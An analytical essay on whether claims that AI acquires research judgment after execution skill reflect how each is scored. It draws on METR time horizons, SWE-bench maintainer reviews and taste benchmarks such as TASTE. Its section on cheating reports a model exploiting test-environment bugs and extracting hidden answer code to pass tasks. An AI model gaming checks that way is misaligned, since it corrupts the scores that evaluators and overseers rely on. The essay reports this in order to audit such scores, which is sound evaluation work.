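# Measurability bias in claims about which research skills AI acquires last

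## The claim that judgment comes last, and how measurement could produce it

Measurability bias is a distortion in a skill profile that arises because some skills are easier to score than others. A skill profile describes how well a system does on several skills relative to one another ("good at algebra, poor at geometry"). Since language models began to write code, run experiments and draft papers on their own, one profile has become very common, in which AI systems learn to carry out research first and learn last, if at all, to judge which research is worth doing. Forecasts of how fast AI development will accelerate rely on that order, as do researchers who wonder which part of their job they will keep.

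Judgment may well come last, but people score it very differently from the ability to do research. A test suite shows within seconds whether a program works, while it can take years to learn whether a research question was worth the effort, and experts may disagree even then. Some of the gap between AI's ability to do research and its ability to judge it could therefore come from the scoring.

### Judgment and execution in one project

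In an ordinary machine-learning project, a researcher might notice that a small language model got worse at arithmetic after her team trained it further on customer-service dialogues.

1. She decides that this is worth a month of her time, ahead of four other oddities on her list. (Judgment.)
2. She guesses that the dialogues contain too few numbers, and picks an experiment to test the guess: mix arithmetic problems back into the training data at 0%, 5% and 20%. (Judgment.)
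3. An assistant writes the script, fixes a crash and launches the three training runs. (Execution.)
4. The assistant scores each trained model on 2,000 arithmetic problems that it never saw in training. (Execution.)
5. The 5% mixture comes out 1.5 points ahead. She decides whether to believe that. (Judgment.)
6. She drops the guess, or gives it another fortnight. (Judgment.)

Research judgment, which much of the literature calls taste, is skill at open-ended research choices: which problem to take up, which experiment to run next, which result to trust, and when to stop. Execution is carrying out a research step when someone else has set the goal and the test for success. The distinction does not depend on difficulty. If a supervisor had told the assistant to repeat the 5% run with five random seeds and report the spread, running the repeats would have been execution, but thinking to ask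 for them took judgment. AI systems do neglect such repeats. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, reviewed transcripts of experts and models working on the same problems. The strongest experts measured the run-to-run spread in their first experiment and later ignored any improvement smaller than it, whereas the model Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

The two skills are not always this easy to separate. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes how the company's staff take on different kinds of tasks as they gain experience. A newcomer fixes an export button that has stopped working. Someone with more experience finds out why the network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Like much real work, finding the network fault requires both skills, because the engineer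 has a fixed goal but has to choose where to look.

Authors also define "taste" differently, so two people who agree that AI lacks it may have different steps of a research project in mind. Jaffe and Sherburn include the choice of problem in their definition, but their benchmark gives the model a fixed problem and measures only how well it designs experiments and interprets the results. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, include the choice of what to read. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, extend the word to any decision with distant consequences, including which implementation a software engineer builds on.

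### Who says that judgment comes last

Anthropic makes the claim most prominently. As part of its evidence on execution, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model, without breaking the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. But Anthropic reports that large gaps persist in choosing goals, and it calls research taste and judgment an area of human comparative advantage "for now". Favaro and Clark allow that AI systems may fail at taste for a time and then acquire it, as they did with explaining jokes.

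*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast of AI progress, has the same order built into its stages. Stage 1 ends when an AI can replace a project's whole coding staff, and stage 2 ends when an AI's research taste matches that of the top human researcher. For stage 1, the forecasters extrapolate a trend measured by the evaluation organisation METR in the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete. They had much less evidence about taste. A commenter under the post said that someone really needs to run experiments on it.

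Kanke (2026) reports in *rTaste* that METR assessed AI agents inside four leading AI companies and found no evidence that any of the companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. But this finding is about delegation, and people delegate most readily what they can check afterwards. A company might therefore have humans set its research agenda even if its agents were rather good at it.

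Another commenter under the AI Futures post, on the forum LessWrong, disagrees, and reads existing studies as putting models from roughly 2024, then about a year old, near the level of a PhD student from a top institution, if not higher, on research taste in machine learning. This reading is generous because, as Kanke notes, the advantage of machine-written ideas in one of the studies disappeared once researchers carried the ideas out. Even if the reading is right, a model with a good student's judgment would still leave an AI company's senior staff with the advantage that Anthropic describes, since companies do not usually let PhD students set the agenda. Part of the disagreement is over which humans to compare models with.

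Judgment is also made up of different skills. Zhong and colleagues find that models take up the directions a research community works on far more readily than the concrete approaches it later pursues. If that holds, AI learns to make some of the grand-sounding choices before some of the humbler ones.

### What a score can and cannot tell

A verifiable task is one whose result anyone can check easily and reliably, for example by running tests. Where no such check exists, evaluators measure a proxy, such as a reviewer's rating, an acceptance or a citation count, in place of the quality they want to know about.

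Validity is the degree to which a measure tracks the quality it is meant to track. Reliability is the degree to which it gives the same result when repeated, for example with other raters. A measure can be high in one and low in the other. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with a coding benchmark whose rankings barely change from run to run. Its problems came from a popular tutorial site, and the top models are the ones that trained on that site, so the scores are very reliable but measure memory rather than coding ability.

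A human baseline is the score that people get on the same items under the same scoring. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, showed eight models pairs of possible next steps for a real project, one recommended by the project's authors and one borrowed from a similar paper. They counted a model as agreeing with the project's authors only if it picked their step in both orders of presentation, and the models' agreement rates ranged from 45.0% to 67.5%. Ten people who tried some of the pairs agreed with the project's authors in 61.1% of their answers, but they were scored differently because each person saw a pair in only one order. Random guessing would have given people a rate of 50% and models a rate of 25%, so Trehan and Chopra rightly decline to compare the two directly.

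### The measurability objection

With these terms the objection to "judgment comes last" takes five lines.

1. People form their picture of what AI systems can do largely from scores.
2. Evaluators score execution mostly on verifiable tasks, where a gain in skill shows up at once.
3. Evaluators score judgment mostly through proxies, which are noisy, or late, or sensitive to something other than judgment.
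4. A system that was equally good at both would therefore tend to score lower on judgment, and would seem to acquire it later.
5. So a profile with execution high and judgment low does not, on its own, show that AI systems acquire judgment last.

Premises 2 and 3 have good support. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure research taste, notes that there are many benchmarks for engineering skills and "not much on non-engineering skills". Zhong and colleagues' explanation is that a test of taste needs a reference for which choices are worth making, and the usual references (expert ratings, fixed targets, the verdicts of other models) are not yet reliable. Trehan and Chopra object that citations and journal decisions arrive years late and reflect visibility and prestige more than quality. Pan and colleagues add that a good choice can look no more reasonable than a bad one when it is made.

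A numerical example illustrates premise 4. Suppose a system makes the right choice 90% of the time in both execution and judgment. Execution is scored with tests that never err, so the system scores 90%. For judgment, suppose that every question has two options and that the label, meaning the answer a benchmark counts as correct, is the opinion of an expert who is wrong a quarter of the time. If the system and the expert make their errors independently, they agree when both are right (0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675) and when both are wrong (0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025), so the system scores 70%. Its judgment score is 20 points lower than its execution score, even though it is equally good at both.

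But the same arithmetic can work against the objection. A researcher who chooses correctly 95% of the time would score 72.5% on those labels, so her true lead of 5 points over the system would shrink to 2.5. Noisy labels lower raw judgment scores, which makes judgment look like a skill AI acquires late, but they also narrow the measured gap between people and machines, which makes AI look closer to human judgment than it is. Anyone who raises the objection should say whether they are disputing a comparison of raw scores or a comparison between people and machines.

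A defender of the claim should challenge premise 1, since Anthropic's staff work with Claude all day and don't need a benchmark to form a view. But daily impressions may have the same bias. In *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research*, a practitioner lists the remaining obstacles and expects nearly all of them to fall within the year. The exception is "ideation and taste", which the practitioner describes as "harder to test". It may be the exception because models are bad at it, or because the practitioner had no quick way to find out. The same ambiguity arises outside research. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports the largest productivity gains from AI in structured, measurable work. AI may help most with such work, but it is certainly also where gains are easiest to notice.

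### Why the order needs a common scale

The claim that AI acquires judgment last means that it reaches some level in judgment after reaching that level in other skills. That level has to mean the same thing for every skill, and a given percentage on different tests doesn't. Suppose a system scores 90% on an execution test and 60% on a judgment test. Programmers average 97% on the execution test, with a standard deviation (the typical spread between people) of 3 points, so the system is 2.3 standard deviations below their average. Researchers average 55% on the judgment test, with a standard deviation of 5 points, so the system is one standard deviation above their average. Compared with people, the system is further along in judgment than in execution, even though its judgment score is the lower percentage.

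These numbers are invented, but people can be tempted to rank skills by real percentages too. The best of the 14 models that Pan and colleagues tested chose the better of two directions on 59.7% of questions, which they take as a sign of limited taste. A model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly with the two directions shown in both orders, so guessing earns 25%. Comparing 59.7% with a score on a bug-fixing benchmark shows which test is harder to score well on, not which skill is ahead.

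Better scales exist. The AI Futures model expresses an AI's taste in standard deviations above the median human researcher. Jaffe and Sherburn use computing time, so a model that matches the best expert attempt with half as much has twice the experimental taste. Their top model, Claude Opus 5.5, scores 2.3 times the expert baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). But the measured rate of improvement still depends on the scale. Frontier models' measured taste has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 on the computing-time scale, but every 14.6 months on a scale of final scores from the same runs. A run that only just matches the expert at the end of its budget scores close to 1 on either scale, so the date when a model matches people is probably safer to compare than its rate of improvement.

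### Three explanations and what each predicts

Suppose the usual profile holds up at first sight, with execution well ahead. There are three ways it could have come about.

The gap may be real, because judgment may be harder for systems of this kind. Anthropic takes seriously the possibility that more data and computing will never produce the judgment of a great researcher. In that case, the gap would persist even when evaluators score both skills in the same way.

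It may be a scoring artifact, as the measurability objection suggests. Then the gap shrinks when evaluators score both skills alike.

The weakness in judgment may instead come from training. Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a score strengthens whatever worked. This is easiest when a quick automatic check can supply the score. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* says its author long thought taste was the hardest skill to automate because it offers neither abundant training data nor verifiable signals. He changed his mind because of Anthropic's study of research detours, though Anthropic had picked the moments in that study because the human had gone astray. If the training explanation is right, the weakness is real, but it affects whatever is hard to verify, in both execution and judgment.

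The predictions separate once each skill has an easy-to-check and a hard-to-check version. The table gives the ability that careful scoring should find.

| Explanation | Execution, easy to check | Execution, hard to check | Judgment, easy to check | Judgment, hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real gap | strong | strong | weak | weak |
| Scoring artifact | strong | strong | strong | strong |
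| Training effect | strong | weak | strong | weak |

Some execution is easy to check, such as making code pass its tests, and some is hard to check, such as making code pleasant for the next engineer to build on. Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark tests judgment that is easy to check, because scoring a submission typically takes under ten minutes. A model that beats experts there is some evidence against the simplest version of the real gap, but the benchmark doesn't test the choice of problem. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring function on four tasks, an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the expert baseline to 0.54 times. A training effect would predict a drop, but this one was not statistically significant, the experts never had to work without the scoring function, and anyone might do worse with less feedback.

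"Scoring both skills alike" can also mean two things. An evaluator can keep the hard-to-check judgment task and score it more carefully, by using more experts or carrying out the research, or she can replace it with a judgment task that is quick to check. If the gap shrinks after the replacement, a scoring artifact and a training effect explain the result equally well. Telling them apart requires careful scoring of the original task, which is far more expensive.

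## Check how execution was scored

Noisy labels can make a system's judgment look 20 points worse than its execution when it is equally good at both. An execution score that is 20 points too high creates the same false gap, so a reader who doubts a skill profile should check that score too, even though it usually seems the more reliable of the two.

### What an automatic check counts

Coding benchmarks usually count how many tests the model's code passes, with each test comparing the code's output on a chosen input with the correct output. Optimisation tasks measure a quantity, such as how fast the code runs, once the code has passed some correctness tests. Neither measures whether another engineer can read the code, whether the documentation explains it, or whether the code fits the rest of the project.

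One of the tasks in METR's *Research Update* (2025) was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting an emoji. The human programmer called a ready-made function to count the characters, while the AI agent wrote its own helper to find every boundary between characters. The 26 test cases compare outputs, so either design can pass them, but the agent's design leaves the project with extra code to maintain.

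An automatic check also doesn't measure whether the task was worth doing. An execution score should leave that out, because choosing the task is a matter of judgment. But a project can require readability and documentation just as firmly as working code, and meeting those requirements is part of execution. A score that omits them covers only the part of execution that is easy to check.

### Test results against human review of the same code

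For its 2025 update, METR gave an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours per task, with an average of 1.3 hours. The agent passed the human author's tests, which it could not see, 38% of the time (give or take 19 points). METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's proposed code changes and found none that a project could accept as they stood.

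Only four of those 15 patches had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and two had other quality problems. One of the four did not correctly do what the task asked. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing patch, about a third of the time the original work took.

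Four patches are too few to estimate how often passing patches are good enough to accept. If 40% were, all four would still be rejected 13% of the time (0.6⁴). METR also reviewed the patches itself, and a project's own maintainers might have been more lenient or stricter.

METR (2026) fixed both weaknesses in a study of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source projects. The benchmark's automatic grader runs tests on each patch. METR asked four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written patches as they would in real life. The patches covered 95 issues and came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR also told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

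The maintainers rejected a large share of the patches that had passed the grader. METR had also mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before, and the maintainers would have merged only 68% of those. Some rejections therefore reflect one reviewer's preferences more than bad code. After correcting for this, METR found that the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the grader's pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

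### From a pass rate to a usable-work rate

METR's average gap between the two rates is 34.9 points before the correction and 24.2 points after it. Together with the 68%, these gaps imply that the five models passed the tests on about 58% of issues and that maintainers would have merged about 23%. For 100 issues, the conversion goes like this:

1. 58 patches pass the tests. Count the other 42 as unusable for now.
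2. Maintainers would merge 23 of the 58.
3. The same maintainers accept only 68% of good human work, so divide 23 by 0.68, which gives 34.
4. The usable-work rate is about 34%, or 24 points below the pass rate.
5. Some of the 42 failed patches may have been good. Maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found one issue (3.7%) where the grader had rejected a valid patch. That adds 42 × 0.037 = 1.6 patches to the 23, and 24.6 divided by 0.68 is 36.

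So a test pass rate of 58% becomes a usable-work rate of about 36%. Step 3 is the weakest because it assumes the maintainers were equally strict with human and AI work. The human patches are public, and if the maintainers recognised some of them and judged them more leniently, 68% is too high and the true rate of usable AI work is above 36%.

Step 3 also compares the models with humans. Every human patch in the sample passes the automatic grader, so accepted human work scores 100 whether tests or maintainers do the grading. On that scale, the models score 58 with tests and about 35 with maintainers. If they scored 45 for judgment on a similar scale (an invented figure), they would look better at execution than at judgment when tests graded execution, but worse when maintainers did.

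METR does not conclude that the models are unable to write acceptable code, because they had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR also thinks better prompting could resolve many of the complaints. A defender of the test scores could fairly say that the complaints about style held the agents to a goal nobody had set, since nobody told them about house style. That defense does not cover the many rejections for functional errors, which The Decoder stressed in its report on the study. In those cases, the patch passed the tests but did not fix the problem.

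The discount may also be out of date. Anthropic reports that many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by June 2026, though they don't all agree. METR's evidence is too weak to show whether the discount grows or shrinks as models improve. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the pass rate, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only the models that were the best of their time.

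### How the choice of tasks shapes the score

Even with perfect grading, the choice of tasks matters a great deal for METR's time horizon, which forecasters use more than any single coding benchmark. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works, so a model with a two-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes people two hours.

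To compute it, METR pays skilled people to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no such times, it uses an estimate. It then runs the model several times on every task, marks each run as a pass or a fail, and fits a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR puts h at 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If β is 0.6, a value chosen for illustration, the formula gives an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and 30% on a 48-hour task.

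METR could not check the last of those figures, because none of the tasks behind it takes longer than 30 hours. Of the 228 tasks in the January version of the suite, only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). In a later post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) found that about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 12 hours could take three.

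Because the suite has so few long tasks, a handful of them can change the result. When METR excluded the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from almost 12 hours to just over seven. METR traced nearly all of the drop to a few optimisation tasks on which the model did very well. It thinks those results are legitimate, so the problem is how heavily the estimate depends on them.

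The progress needed to multiply the time horizon by a given factor also depends on where the horizon starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 26 AI systems and found that tasks barely get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

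METR also selects tasks that a program can score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as self-contained and well specified, and warns that most jobs don't consist of such tasks. When METR converted its SWE-bench results into time horizons, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when scored by tests and about 8 minutes when scored by maintainers. These values are rough because SWE-bench issues cover a narrow range of lengths, but METR considers the large difference between them robust.

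Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that mechanical scoring pushes benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks, and that companies' internal data show much weaker performance on real work. OpenAI published some of its internal data in *Research acceleration* (2026). In October 2026 its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. That suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours on OpenAI's own work. In June, METR's standard method had put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours.

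The contrast is probably smaller than it looks. METR's times are for capable people who are new to the task, like a new hire. If OpenAI's estimates are for staff who already know the code, a three-hour task at OpenAI would take longer by METR's measure. The variation in OpenAI's results across types of work is more useful for reading a skill profile. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them, and 25% in writing code for the systems that serve a trained model to users. Much of this work is execution, so an evaluator could get an "execution" score almost anywhere between 25% and 79% by choosing the tasks.

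METR has since broadened its own choice of tasks. In November it published Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Tasks like this are closer to real research, but they require judgment as well as execution. Anyone comparing a score that includes them with a judgment score should check whether the same skill counts toward both.

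### When the model cheats

An automatic check can also give a model credit for a task it didn't solve. METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its time-horizon tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task. In one case the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

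METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gives GPT-5.6 Sol a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Leaving the attempts out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the long tasks then have no data. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement.

Grading only the results would have counted the cheating as success, so the unaudited score is at least 24 times the audited one. The audited score could be too low, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. But a reader who sees a very long horizon should ask whether anyone read the transcripts and how they handled suspicious runs.

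### Errors that make execution look worse

Some tests reject correct solutions. Suppose an issue calls for an error message whenever a user enters a negative number, and the test passes only if the message matches the original author's exact wording. A model that words the message differently fails, even though its code resolves the issue. OpenAI explains that this happens in benchmarks built from open-source projects because developers write the tests in a patch to validate one specific change and don't intend them to define every acceptable solution.

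In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed to solve. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, so a flawless programmer could lose as many as 16 points on these alone. Real models probably lose fewer, since some of their failures are genuine. METR's much lower figure of one issue in 27 comes from a small, non-random sample, but it counts actual patches that maintainers would have accepted. In its audit, OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores.

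Time horizons can be too low as well. METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for the failed attempts, and horizons rose by 28% to 47%. But according to METR, random error in the estimated task lengths tends to inflate the best models' horizons. Removing it might lower them by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut. Together, a 30% cut and a rise of 28% to 47% would leave a horizon within about 10% of its original value.

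### Which way the errors point

Anthropic's training-code task shows that some execution scores need little correction. Anthropic fixes the goal and the metric in advance, and Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic wants to reduce the running time itself, so the score measures the goal directly. The rise in speedup from about 3-fold to about 52-fold within a year is therefore good evidence that models became much better at this type of execution. It doesn't show that they are 13 times as good as a skilled person, who reaches 4-fold within a working day but might get far beyond that in a month. The speedup also doesn't measure whether anyone could maintain the faster code.

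When other people have to build on the work, scoring errors mostly overstate how good execution is. METR's comparison lowers the average pass rate by 24 points, and correcting for patches that the grader wrongly rejected raises it by only about two. Even adding back the 16 points that a flawless programmer could lose to flawed tests would not offset the drop. For time horizons, the known statistical errors roughly cancel, but undetected cheating and favoring tidy tasks both inflate the result.

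The real gap between execution and judgment is therefore probably smaller than the gap in raw scores, even before anyone rescores judgment. Execution scores need the largest correction for models from 2024 and 2025 and for work that has to meet a project's full standards, and almost none for a task like Anthropic's. The correction applies to the parts of execution that are hard to check, which is where a training effect would leave models weakest.

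## Score judgment by expert ratings, and correct for disagreement among the experts

Evaluators usually score judgment by asking experts which of two research proposals they prefer, then counting how often a model prefers the same one. They can use a short formula to correct the model's score based on how much the experts disagree with one another, as long as the experts' mistakes are random.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, built such a test for AI safety research as part of Anthropic's Fellows Program. They estimate that experienced researchers agree with the test's labels 77% of the time. The best of the 19 models they tried, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, while random guessing would agree 50% of the time.

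### How opinions became labels

Claude Opus 4.6 started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had pitched to the Fellows Program and inferred questions that might have prompted them. Baig and colleagues added some questions of their own and removed the weak ones, leaving 45. The model then wrote 80 proposals per question, and several rounds of mostly automatic filtering cut these to three per question, or 135 in total, each under 300 words. The filters favoured proposals that resembled the human ones, so the raters mostly compared proposals that had passed the same filters.

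The rating went as follows.

1. Four of the 10 researchers took each question. All 10 had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. They worked alone for 90 minutes on five questions, which is six minutes per proposal.
2. They gave every proposal an overall score from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a typical language-model idea, a 3 meant something a research fellow might pitch over lunch, and a 5 meant the work of a full-time researcher. For each question they also reported weak, medium or strong confidence.
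3. The four split into two pairs. Each pair spent an hour per five questions on its disagreements, and then each member revised her own scores.
4. Baig and colleagues took all the proposals that a researcher had scored with strong confidence after discussion, and compared them two at a time, even when they answered different questions. They kept a pair if her scores differed by at least 2 points. Her preference became the label.
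5. That left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. With a cap of 10 appearances per proposal, 92 pairs remained, built from 50 proposals.

To measure human performance, Baig and colleagues compared each label with the scores of researchers who had never discussed the proposals with the person whose scores produced the label. Often nobody else had scored both proposals, so they combined scores from two people. Suppose Ana gave proposal A a 4 and proposal B a 2, which makes A the label. Ben, from another discussion pair, gave A a 3, and Chloe gave B a 2. Their combined scores favor A, which agrees with the label. If Chloe had also given B a 3, the comparison would have been a tie and would not have counted.

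This procedure gave 77.4% agreement on 85 pairs. It probably underestimates agreement a little, because Ben may be a harsher marker than Chloe. On the 50 pairs where the same other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. But dropping ties makes the humans look better compared with a model, which has to answer every time. Counting the seven tied pairs as half right would lower the 77% to 75%.

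### What raised the agreement

Before any filtering, the researchers agreed with each other 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone did not help, as agreement across all levels of confidence was 49% afterward. But for judgments that researchers held with strong confidence, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after it.

Baig and colleagues checked whether talking helped these confident raters more than averaging scores would have. Averaging each confident rater's first scores with her discussion partner's gave 57%, so the conversation seems to have added something. But the 68% comes from 58 comparisons and the 59% from about 70, so the nine-point difference could easily be chance.

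Keeping only pairs with wide score gaps raised agreement further, from 64% to 79% for proposals that answered different questions. This filter removes careless errors, but it also removes close calls, so the remaining pairs test whether a model can tell a strong proposal from a weak one. A researcher deciding how to spend the next month has usually discarded the weak ones already and is choosing among several that look good. The 77% may also be slightly optimistic, because Baig and colleagues estimated it from the same data they used to justify their filters.

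Baig and colleagues also ran a side experiment without these precautions. Researchers compared human-written proposals with machine-written ones, without discussing them or rating their own confidence. Each side won about half the time, and the raters agreed with each other only about half the time. Raters whose choices are close to random will produce a roughly even split between any two sets of proposals, even if one set is better. Baig and colleagues rightly treat the result as mostly noise.

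### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The two most common causes were different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases (23%), and different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty (21%). In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 6% both found the text confusing. In 9%, one of them did not know relevant earlier work, and in 5% they differed over how far a proposal answered its question. The rest had other causes.

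Misreadings are close to random noise, and a conversation can fix them. Differences over facts and priorities are harder to resolve. In one recorded discussion, a researcher defended a proposal as a simple first step that she had not seen anyone take, while her partner thought it lacked novelty. They agreed to disagree and barely changed their rankings.

Such differences also affect all of a person's labels in the same way. This matters a good deal in TASTE, because one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels. An evaluator who used different but equally good researchers could have got noticeably different labels, much as a paper's acceptance at a conference depends partly on who reviews it.

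### Where the models went wrong

The models were given the same instructions as the researchers. For each pair, a model gave the probability that a particular researcher had scored the first proposal higher. Baig and colleagues presented the proposals in both orders, with and without the questions that had prompted them, and averaged the answers. The models' scores ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Fable 5, with Kimi K3 at 59%.

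Swapping the order of the proposals changed the most order-sensitive model's probabilities by an average of 25 percentage points, and Fable 5's by only four. Models whose probabilities changed more tended to score lower, even though averaging over both orders cancels any simple preference for the first or second position.

The other weakness was that the models often judged two proposals for the same question by how well they answered it. The instructions said that every proposal answered its question well enough and that raters should concentrate on the quality of the idea. How well the proposals answered the question still drove 42% of the models' written justifications for same-question pairs, compared with 5% for pairs from different questions. Hiding the question raised five leading models' accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 points on average. Fable 5's accuracy rose from 31%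 to 47%.

A score of 31% is worse than guessing, so Fable 5 was following a rule that often led it to the wrong answer. The rule may come from training that rewards models for answering what they are asked. This is arguably a milder fault than being unable to recognise a good project, but it would still harm a research group that used the model to choose between proposals.

The wording of the prompt also affected the scores. When Baig and colleagues asked the models for their own judgment instead of a prediction about a particular researcher, Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46%. Opus 5's rise is two-thirds the size of the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers.

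### Did anyone have enough time?

Reading and discussion together took about 10 minutes per proposal. A mentor deciding whether two people should spend four months on a project would want to look up earlier work and perhaps try a small experiment first. The models also had no literature search, and each answered without discussion. Both scores might therefore be well below what either side can do.

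Extra effort does seem to help the best model, Fable 5. It scored 48% at its lowest reasoning setting and 60% at its highest. When it scored proposals one at a time, it rose from 46% to 58%, and it was the only model to improve in both formats. Weak agreement in the researchers' first scores suggests that six minutes is too little for most of them on most questions.

The time limit also makes the comparison uneven, because each researcher had talked to a colleague before settling on her final scores. The result shows only that a model working alone trails researchers who have each had a short discussion. It is unknown whether the model would still trail them if both sides had a week to read. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two machine-written proposals, chosen from 40, in a real selection round. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and none of the reviewers noticed that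 a model had written them. Baig and colleagues suspect that quick reviews can be misleading, and they attribute the 37th place partly to the limits of hurried review.

### Correcting for random errors

Assume that one proposal in each pair really is the better research project. Let q be the share of labels that pick it, and let a be the share of pairs on which the model picks it. If the model's errors and the labels' errors are independent, the earlier calculation for noisy labels takes the general form

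observed agreement = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

Nobody knows q, but agreement between researchers gives an estimate. If the researchers who supplied the labels and those who checked them are equally accurate, and their errors are independent too, the same reasoning gives

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.77

The correction then takes three steps.

1. Solve for q: (1 + √(2 × 0.77 − 1)) / 2 = 0.87. The labels are right 87% of the time.
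2. Put that into the first equation with Fable 5's score: 0.60 = 0.87a + 0.13(1 − a).
3. Solve for a: (0.60 − 0.13) / (0.87 − 0.13) = 0.64.

The researchers' true accuracy is 87% and Fable 5's is 64%, so the true gap is 23 points, compared with 17 in the raw scores. As in the earlier example, random errors lowered the model's score, here by four points, but also made the gap look smaller.

Whatever the particular numbers, independent errors can only make a gap look smaller, because the true gap equals the raw gap divided by 2q − 1, which is never more than 1. This holds even if the raters aren't equally accurate. The labels are probably more accurate than the checks, because the labels come from confident researchers while the checks include unconfident ones. If 95% of the labels are right, the checkers' accuracy works out to 80% and Fable 5's to 61%, a gap of 19 points.

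The correction also assumes that every pair is equally hard. If the researchers made all their mistakes on the same half of the pairs, 77% agreement would imply an average accuracy of 82%.

By the same formula, the researchers' 53% agreement on their first scores corresponds to an accuracy of about 62%, very close to Fable 5's 64%. These figures don't show that the model matches a researcher working alone, because the first scores cover many close calls that the final 92 pairs leave out. But they suggest that "expert level" on this kind of task depends heavily on how much help the expert gets.

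### When the experts share a preference

The calculation so far assumes that the raters' errors are independent. Suppose instead that researchers in this field all favor proposals that sound novel, and that sounding novel is unrelated to how a project turns out. Two researchers would then often agree on the wrong proposal, so they could still agree 77% of the time even if each one's accuracy was well below 87%.

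In the table, the researchers' agreement is fixed at 77% and Fable 5's score at 60%, while the share of correct labels varies. The calculations assume that the researchers are as accurate as the labels and that Fable 5 does not share their leaning.

| Researchers' true accuracy (q) | Fable 5's true accuracy (a) | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 64% | researchers |
| 80% | 67% | researchers |
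| about 72% | about 72% | neither |
| 70% | 75% | Fable 5 |
| 65% | 83% | Fable 5 |

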